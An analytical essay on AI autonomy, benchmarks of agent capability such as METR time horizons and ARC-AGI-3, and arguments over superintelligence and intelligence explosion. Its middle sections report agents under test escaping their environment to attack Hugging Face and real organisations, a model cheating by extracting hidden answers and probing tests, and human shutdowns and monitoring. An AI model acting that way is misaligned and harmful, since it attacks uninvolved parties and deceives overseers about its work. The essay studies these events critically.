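The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI contains a mistake. *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) identifies two premises in that argument. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligent machine's only goal might be to make paperclips.

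Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that AI could surpass human intelligence, seems to require general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to think about one's ends. A machine able to outwit humanity in every field should also be able to ask whether a goal such as making paperclips is worth pursuing. The second premise, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, is plausible if intelligence is only skill at finding means to a given end. If the two premises use the word differently, the conclusion doesn't follow.

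This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that a machine smarter than us at everything would be incapable of questioning its goal. But the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2021 that the argument for risk still holds. One reason is that it's possible to think about a goal without being moved by the conclusion. A con man may understand why people value honesty and use that understanding to cheat them. Similarly, a machine could argue very well that making paperclips is pointless and still go on making them.

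The risk argument also doesn't depend on full human general intelligence. Skill at finding ways to reach a goal would be enough if it covered the right fields, such as planning, persuasion and computer security. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with only this kind of intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. So their objection weakens one version of the argument more than it weakens the underlying worry.

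### What agents under test did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack in a supposedly isolated environment when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

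Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has since used a simulation to measure how often models attack targets outside their assignment. GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3%.

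Inherited aims explain part of this. People had asked the agents to hack, and developers had trained them to do well on tests. These aims may explain nearly all of Anthropic's case, because an agent that mistook a real organisation for part of the exercise would have been pursuing its assigned goal against the wrong target. But nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so we still need to explain why they did.

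According to METR, the models seemed to be motivated mainly by a desire to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less by a desire to steal the answers. This fits the idea of a sub-goal well, since knowing how the scorer awards points helps in getting a high score. However, METR had to infer the motive, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its behaviour.

To apply List's test for whether the agents wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake, we would need to know whether they would have made the same effort when it could not affect their score, and whether they would have kept it up if it lowered their score. We can't learn this from METR's finding about a single incident. Until someone runs such a test, the simpler explanation is that understanding the scorer was a sub-goal.

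Training might also turn a sub-goal into an end. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food provided energy, and people now enjoy sweeteners that provide none. If training rewarded agents often enough for working out how scorers behave, they might keep doing it even when it no longer brought a reward. Such an aim would be the machine's own, as the bacterium's is, because nobody intended it. But the machine would not have strong autonomy unless it could also examine the aim and give it up.

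Jaeger wrote in 2023 that AI would remain confined to the world of symbols for the foreseeable future and would rely on people to affect the physical world. He concluded that AGI running free outside its intended environment was extremely unlikely. OpenAI's agents were not AGI, so they haven't proved that forecast wrong. But they did get out of their intended environment, even though they may have had nothing of their own at stake.

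## How much can present systems do without people?

An agent can work unsupervised without having any aims of its own. This weak autonomy is fairly easy to measure, because we can give a system a job, leave it alone and see whether it finishes. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled person.

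### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has a set of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets from these tasks to a time horizon:

- METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates.
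- An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Software and human reviewers also look for attempts in which the agent cheated.
- METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

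P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time people need for a task, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. Suppose that h is four hours and k is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row doesn't count as a thousand-hour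 task, because a thousand agents could do them at once.

The people METR times on its tasks have about five years' experience on average, but they know no more about each project than a new employee would. Someone who knew the project might finish much sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

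### From minutes to days

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
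| GPT-6 Astra | Released September 2026 | About a working week |

The first four figures come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. The figure for Astra is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes it from a report in The Information about METR's newest tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

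The individual figures are imprecise. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, well below the one in the table. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes but thought the true value could be from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

The trend is much clearer than any one point on it, because errors of 20%, or even a factor of two, are small compared with the overall growth. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

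### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using until the autumn of 2026. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time. If the agent succeeds at almost everything, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and a few results on the longest tasks can move that point a long way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as placing Mythos Preview "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks.

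Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

Depending on how METR counted these attempts, the 50% horizon came out as:

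- about 11.3 hours if they were failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours
- about 71 hours if METR discarded them, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if they were successes

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded, partly from other test results that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

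Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. But it is the right choice for judging whether an agent can work unsupervised. A real client's problem usually has no hidden answer to copy, and when an agent fools the tests, someone else has to discover that the work isn't done.

### Tasks that need judgment

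METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and some that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that progress on some capabilities is still exponential but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

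We would expect this if the models' progress depends on verifiers, since nobody has a program that can check whether a new test of AI will be worth running.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart seriously misleads people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites internal OpenAI and Google data showing that agents succeed only at much shorter tasks. He writes that the length of tasks agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

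Naam is right that benchmarks favour jobs with a clear finish, and data from people's actual work are a valuable correction. But those data also have a selection problem, because researchers choose which jobs to give an agent. They may choose harder jobs as agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even as ability rose. Naam also says little about Anthropic, which had not published comparable data. His evidence is a good reason not to equate a one-week horizon with a week of an experienced employee's work, but it is weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving.

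### Games without instructions

METR tells its agents what they have to do, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without stated rules or aims. The player has to experiment to work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the same model, each obtained with a different harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record when it gets long.

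| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning effort and no memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the surrounding software mattered more than the reasoning setting. It also notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness.

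OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete all six levels of one game when its reasoning was retained and its records were condensed. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

Engineers helped Astra by writing its memory software, but ARC Prize describes nothing in either harness that amounts to advice on how to play. OpenAI's engineers wrote one piece of software for all the games and didn't have to step in during them. That is more like giving an employee a filing cabinet than supervising her work. A person who forgot all her thoughts between moves, except what she had written down, would probably play worse too.

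ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the lower score as well. It thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth remembering, and the common harness allows a fair comparison between companies. The 62.7% is therefore the better measure of how Astra compares with other models, while the 99.9% better reflects what a complete system can do unsupervised.

The complete system also learned quickly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished each level. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need far more trial and error than people, and admits that this did not happen.

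In a third setup, people also gave Astra a place to run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. The designer of each game sets the goal and the player only has to discover it, although ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests. Being good at discovering goals requires only weak autonomy.

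### What companies report about their own research

AI companies now use agents for much of the work of building AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels that matter most at present:

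- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It does large pieces of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

At AL5, no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a system that would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

By August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Even when Claude leads, a person still makes the request and watches over the result.

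Claude produced the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. A separate grader offers little protection if both models overrate the same kinds of work. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

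The rise from 1% to 26% could also exaggerate how much changed. If many kinds of work were just short of AL4 in February, a moderate improvement would have brought them all to that level by August.

METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, based on what they were told, research advanced mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is compatible with Anthropic's index but is not a full independent check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative.

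OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a human-directed system that can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a member of the research staff worked.

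The same post reports that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of explanation, so we can't tell how much help the agents needed. It also leaves out the tasks that failed. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, so OpenAI has a version of Anthropic's self-rating problem. But OpenAI was advertising its progress, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often people had to step in.

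### Good engineers, poor researchers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research ability without relying on an AI company's ratings. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public, so AI agents could not have memorised the findings. They gave an agent each paper's main question without its findings, then asked some of the original researchers, who knew the question extremely well, to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

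One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data meets data of a different kind. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had its own virtual computer, web access, credits for renting specialised processors and $3,000 to spend on using the model. It had five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

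The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty setups on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Apart from routine help such as supplying passwords, the researchers intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft.

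The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting and noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

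Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the failures. Reviews by other AI systems identified many of the same weaknesses as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of starting again. The agents that proved theorems in Lean could use a checker to confirm that they had succeeded, whereas these agents had to decide for themselves what a good answer would be.

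Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, so the verdict on Opus 4.8 may be out of date. However, METR found in November that its staff had no use for any of the AI-designed tests, which suggests that poor judgment is still a problem.

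### What people still provide

The help that people give AI systems is of several kinds, and only some of it is clearly shrinking.

| Input | What people do now | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Directing each step | Supervise, and step in on many longer tasks | Shrinking |
| Fixing software problems | Deal with the few that agents can't | Shrinking |
| Checking results | Review code and a small selection of agents' actions | Mixed |
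| Goals and priorities | Choose the projects and judge which results to pursue | No clear trend |
| Computing power | Pay for it and decide how to divide it | No sign of shrinking |
| Electricity and repairs | Run power stations and replace broken equipment | No trend in these studies |
| The decision to run a system | Start, restrict and stop it | No sign of shrinking |

Checking is the hardest to classify. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the need for human checking grew until review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But software does nearly all the checking of agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, where about 30,000 were at work at any one time in August. The monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week and passed about 50 to people.

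Less human checking doesn't necessarily mean that AI agents have become more capable. People might check less because the work has become reliable, because automatic checks have improved, or because there is too much to read. Only the first reason would mean that the agents need less supervision, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason not to assume that the work has become reliable.

OpenAI states that its staff set research priorities, decide which ideas to pursue and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also reports that high-level planning accounts for only a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. That is weak evidence by itself that people set the goals, because a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the project's code.

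The studies above cover work that agents can do on a computer, so they aren't evidence that people are becoming less necessary for building power stations or replacing failed processors. Depending on people for power and hardware doesn't make an agent's work less autonomous in the weak sense, just as relying on others for electricity doesn't make a mathematician's work less autonomous. But the dependence matters because whoever supplies the power and hardware can also withdraw them.

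People used that control several times in 2026 and could stop a particular system quickly. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and the processors allocated to Astra-class training fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models because they considered it too valuable to leave idle, so total use hardly changed.

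The control also depends on someone noticing a problem in time. In July, OpenAI shut the service down only after its agents had done the damage, the delay Wiener worried about in 1960.

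## Would machines that match people go on to surpass them by far?

A machine can surpass people "by far" only if there is a scale of intelligence on which it can be far ahead, and some critics deny that such a scale exists. One of the best known, the psychologist Steven Pinker, rejects the picture of intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing. He does not object to the idea of a thinking machine, however. He defends the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a kind of information processing, and he credits Turing and others with letting students of the mind "do without spiritualism".

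### Mechanisms or a quantity?

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argues that people who predict doom from AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that handles certain kinds of problem well and others badly, and it depends on knowledge of the world that it can get only by observing and experimenting.

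Pinker had argued along these lines in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A blog post about that exchange, *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), connects his view with his research on how people form the past tense of regular and irregular verbs, which required him to work out specific mental mechanisms in detail. After years of such work, he would naturally ask what a "more intelligent" machine does differently.

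Alexander replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. In his view, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, the same process will produce further models, and at some point they will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below human level.

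In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email discussion in which he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and several others were more impressed by its blunders. For example, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected larger models to get such things right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question easily. Pinker now concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to a Chinese news report on his letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

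Alexander is right that sceptics have repeatedly placed the limit too low. But there was a reason to expect a limit near human level, since pretraining rewards models for imitating people. Voting and reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the people it imitates, so this is not a general limit. Progress could still slow near human level in fields where nobody can check the answers.

### What one factor explains

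Alexander also offers evidence that a single scale is useful. He cites a study by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which one factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

To find such a factor, researchers look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to another. If n tests all correlate with one another to the same degree, ρ, the share of the total variation that this sum captures is

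(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With eight tests and a correlation of 0.77, the share is about 80%. So, roughly, a model that is good at one of the tests is usually good at the others. The 80% is a share of the variation across all the tests together, so Alexander is wrong to describe it as 80% on any benchmark.

This regularity is real, and nobody would have predicted it from Pinker's description of intelligence. But it doesn't show that one mechanism is behind all the models' abilities. Among people aged two to thirty, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, developers give larger models more text and computing power as well as more weights, which could improve many separate mechanisms at once. Pinker could therefore accept the 80% figure and keep his view of intelligence.

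If many mechanisms improve together only because developers work on all of them at once, a machine that is far ahead of people in mathematics may not be far ahead in, say, judging whether an experiment is worth running.

Alexander also cites research that found a general factor in rats and across primate species, and suggests that animal intelligence may be a simple function of the number of neurons. This seems too simple. Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a human. Pilot whales may be much more intelligent than anyone realises, but it is more likely that the arrangement of neurons matters too. Evidence for a general factor among people is not evidence that other species and machines fall on the same linear scale. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment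 and Intelligence*, suggests that the long dispute over whether human intelligence has a general factor led people to assume that they do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has built a scale of this kind for AI models. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so that one can compare models that took different tests, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

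score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, choosing those that best fit the known results. GPT-4 comes out at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

These numbers rank models and roughly predict their results on tests they haven't taken. However, the zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, so Astra's 11% higher score does not make it 11% more capable than GPT-5. Adding 1,000 to the score of every model and every benchmark would not change any prediction. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than people in every field, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls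 to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. That phrase has no meaning on a scale like Epoch AI's, where ratios depend on where zero is set.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues more generally that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The essay quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who defined intelligence in 1923 as what the tests test, and criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for ranking models by school grade, from preschooler to smart high schooler. Children pass through those grades in order, but the grades may not be equal steps along one line. This is a good objection to predicting a date for superintelligence by extending a straight line through the grades. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a later model can do nearly everything an earlier one could, and more.

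### A cruise ship is bigger than a person

In the spoof paper *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), Ben Garfinkel and colleagues ridiculed the denial that intelligence can be placed on a scale by arguing that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Alexander uses the paper against Pinker. A cruise ship is bigger than any person, even though size has no single definition. A snake can be longer than a person but much less tall, and a short, fat man may or may not be bigger than a tall, thin one.

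The joke works because a cruise ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier than a person, so nobody has to decide how many kilograms are worth a metre. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a common scale either, so Pinker's objection does not show that superintelligence is impossible or meaningless. But the joke does not show that machines will become superintelligent. Today's systems surpass people in some abilities but not in others.

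Alexander thinks AI's weak spots will disappear, since an AI that keeps improving must eventually pass people even at what it does worst. That follows only if its worst abilities don't level off below ours. So far, many weak abilities have improved a great deal, but abilities that developers can't easily score have improved less.

One can also say how far ahead a machine is without a general scale, by measuring the lead in each field. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a player who is d points ahead can expect to score

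1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, no player can be far better than a sensible adult, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Most fields are somewhere in between. Pinker's point about observation applies here, because missing facts limit how much anyone can gain by thinking harder. A machine doesn't need to be omniscient to surpass us, but in some fields there may be little room above the best human experts.

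### The competitor might be everyone

One person may also be too low a standard for judging a machine's intelligence. An article in The Conversation from February 2026 argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, language took thousands of years and countless speakers to develop, and diverse groups that communicate well can outperform their best member. The article concludes that the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence is more hype than insight, because AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate.

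The right comparison depends on the question. We can compare a machine with an accountant to judge whether it could do an accountant's job, but to judge whether machines could take over science, we need to compare them with laboratories, journals and universities. No individual could build a modern processor from raw materials, and neither could a machine that only equalled an individual.

But later events have weakened the article's claim about isolation. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages during the attack on Hugging Face, and about 10,000 worked at once on the Navier–Stokes proof. If groups of people outperform individuals, groups of machines might also outperform single machines. Copies of one model will probably gain less from working together than people do, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

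Training another human expert takes decades, but once a machine matches an expert, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow, day and night. Machines that are each no better than a human expert might therefore outperform a whole profession through numbers and speed, without any improvement in their design.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good predicted something more dramatic, which he called an intelligence explosion. In simplified form, he argued as follows:

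1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

This begins with a machine that is already far ahead of us, so it can't tell us whether a machine that only matches us would pull ahead. The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used AI for a system at human level or above, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

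1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers allowed "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

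He supports premise 2 by distinguishing methods we can extend from those we can't. Having a child produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't reach a higher level by doing it more thoroughly. If engineers reach human level by a method they can improve, such as with a better learning procedure or more computing power, they can probably go further. Machine learning looks extendible, but extending a method that relied entirely on imitating people might only produce a better imitation.

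Premise 3 also requires that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers saw that treating intelligence as one quantity might be a problem, so he also gave a version of the argument that doesn't. Suppose a system has some ability, G, that includes the ability to make systems with more of G. If other abilities tend to rise as G does, they will rise during the intelligence explosion too. This avoids part of Pinker's objection, since skill at AI research could be G even if intelligence in general is not a quantity. But we would still need evidence that other abilities rise with G, because an AI could become excellent at AI research and remain poor at medicine.

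### When small gains add up

Whether machines that design their successors would improve faster and faster depends on how each gain compares with the one before. The figures below are points of improvement on an imaginary scale, and each round is one generation designing the next.

| Gains in successive rounds | Total after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5, … (each half the last) | Just under 20 | Never more than 20 |
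| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, … (10 divided by the round) | About 29 | No limit, but 100 takes over 12,000 rounds |
| 10, 10, 10, … | 100 | No limit, at a steady rate |
| 10, 12, 14.4, … (each a fifth larger) | About 260 | No limit, at a growing rate |

If each gain is a fixed multiple, r, of the last, and r is less than one, the total gain can never exceed the first gain divided by 1 − r. If the first gain is 10 and each later gain is half the one before, the limit is 10 / 0.5 = 20. A feedback loop in which machines design better machines in every round therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion.

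Diminishing returns don't imply a low ceiling either. In the second row, each gain is smaller than the last, yet the total grows without limit. Even if there is a ceiling, it might be very high. If the first gain were 1,000 points instead of 10, and each later gain were half the one before, the total would approach 2,000.

The pace of progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If rounds with equal gains took a year, then six months, then three months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. No physical process could continue like that, because machines take time to build, train and test, but it could go a long way before reaching that limit. If each round took twice as long as the last, progress would soon seem to stall, even with equal gains.

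### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, a software engineer who later created the ARC benchmarks, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that Good had misunderstood what makes people capable. A brain achieves little without a body, an education and a civilisation. Children who grew up without human contact did not become geniuses, and people with extremely high IQs mostly don't make extraordinary discoveries. Chollet concluded that improving the brain alone soon stops helping, because its surroundings then limit what it can achieve.

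He adds that many existing processes already improve themselves. Science, for example, produces better instruments, better methods and more scientists, all of which help science. Yet he reckons that scientific progress has been roughly steady even though effort has grown exponentially. His explanation is that problems get harder, researchers must read and coordinate more, and the part that improves slowest holds back the rest.

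In *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn physics, so the brain makes an enormous difference even if the environment is necessary too. He added that human brains evolved from those of our ape ancestors without anything like an exponential increase in evolutionary effort. This is a good reply to the claim that better brains hardly help, but a weaker one to the comparison with science, because evolution didn't involve running a laboratory or waiting for its results to improve the next generation's design.

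Chollet's example is ambiguous, though. Science improved itself slowly, but the scientists remained human, with much the same brains and working lives. An intelligence explosion is supposed to begin when the researchers start to improve as well.

### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to accelerate over a long period, and that defenders of the hypothesis have not given nearly enough evidence that it would. He gives several reasons to expect that it wouldn't: researchers usually find the easy ideas first, some step in the process becomes a bottleneck, physical resources run out, and many measures of performance improve only steadily while computing power grows exponentially.

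Sam Altman has in effect agreed with the last point. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes him as saying that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, each tenfold increase in resources brings the same improvement as the last. To keep the process going, each model would need to help its owners obtain or save ten times the resources it took itself.

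Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find comes largely from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Yet chips kept improving because the number of researchers grew. It doubled about four times, an eighteen-fold increase, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period. So each doubling of research effort went with roughly five doublings of density. For the whole American economy, the same economists' estimates imply that each doubling of effort went with only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

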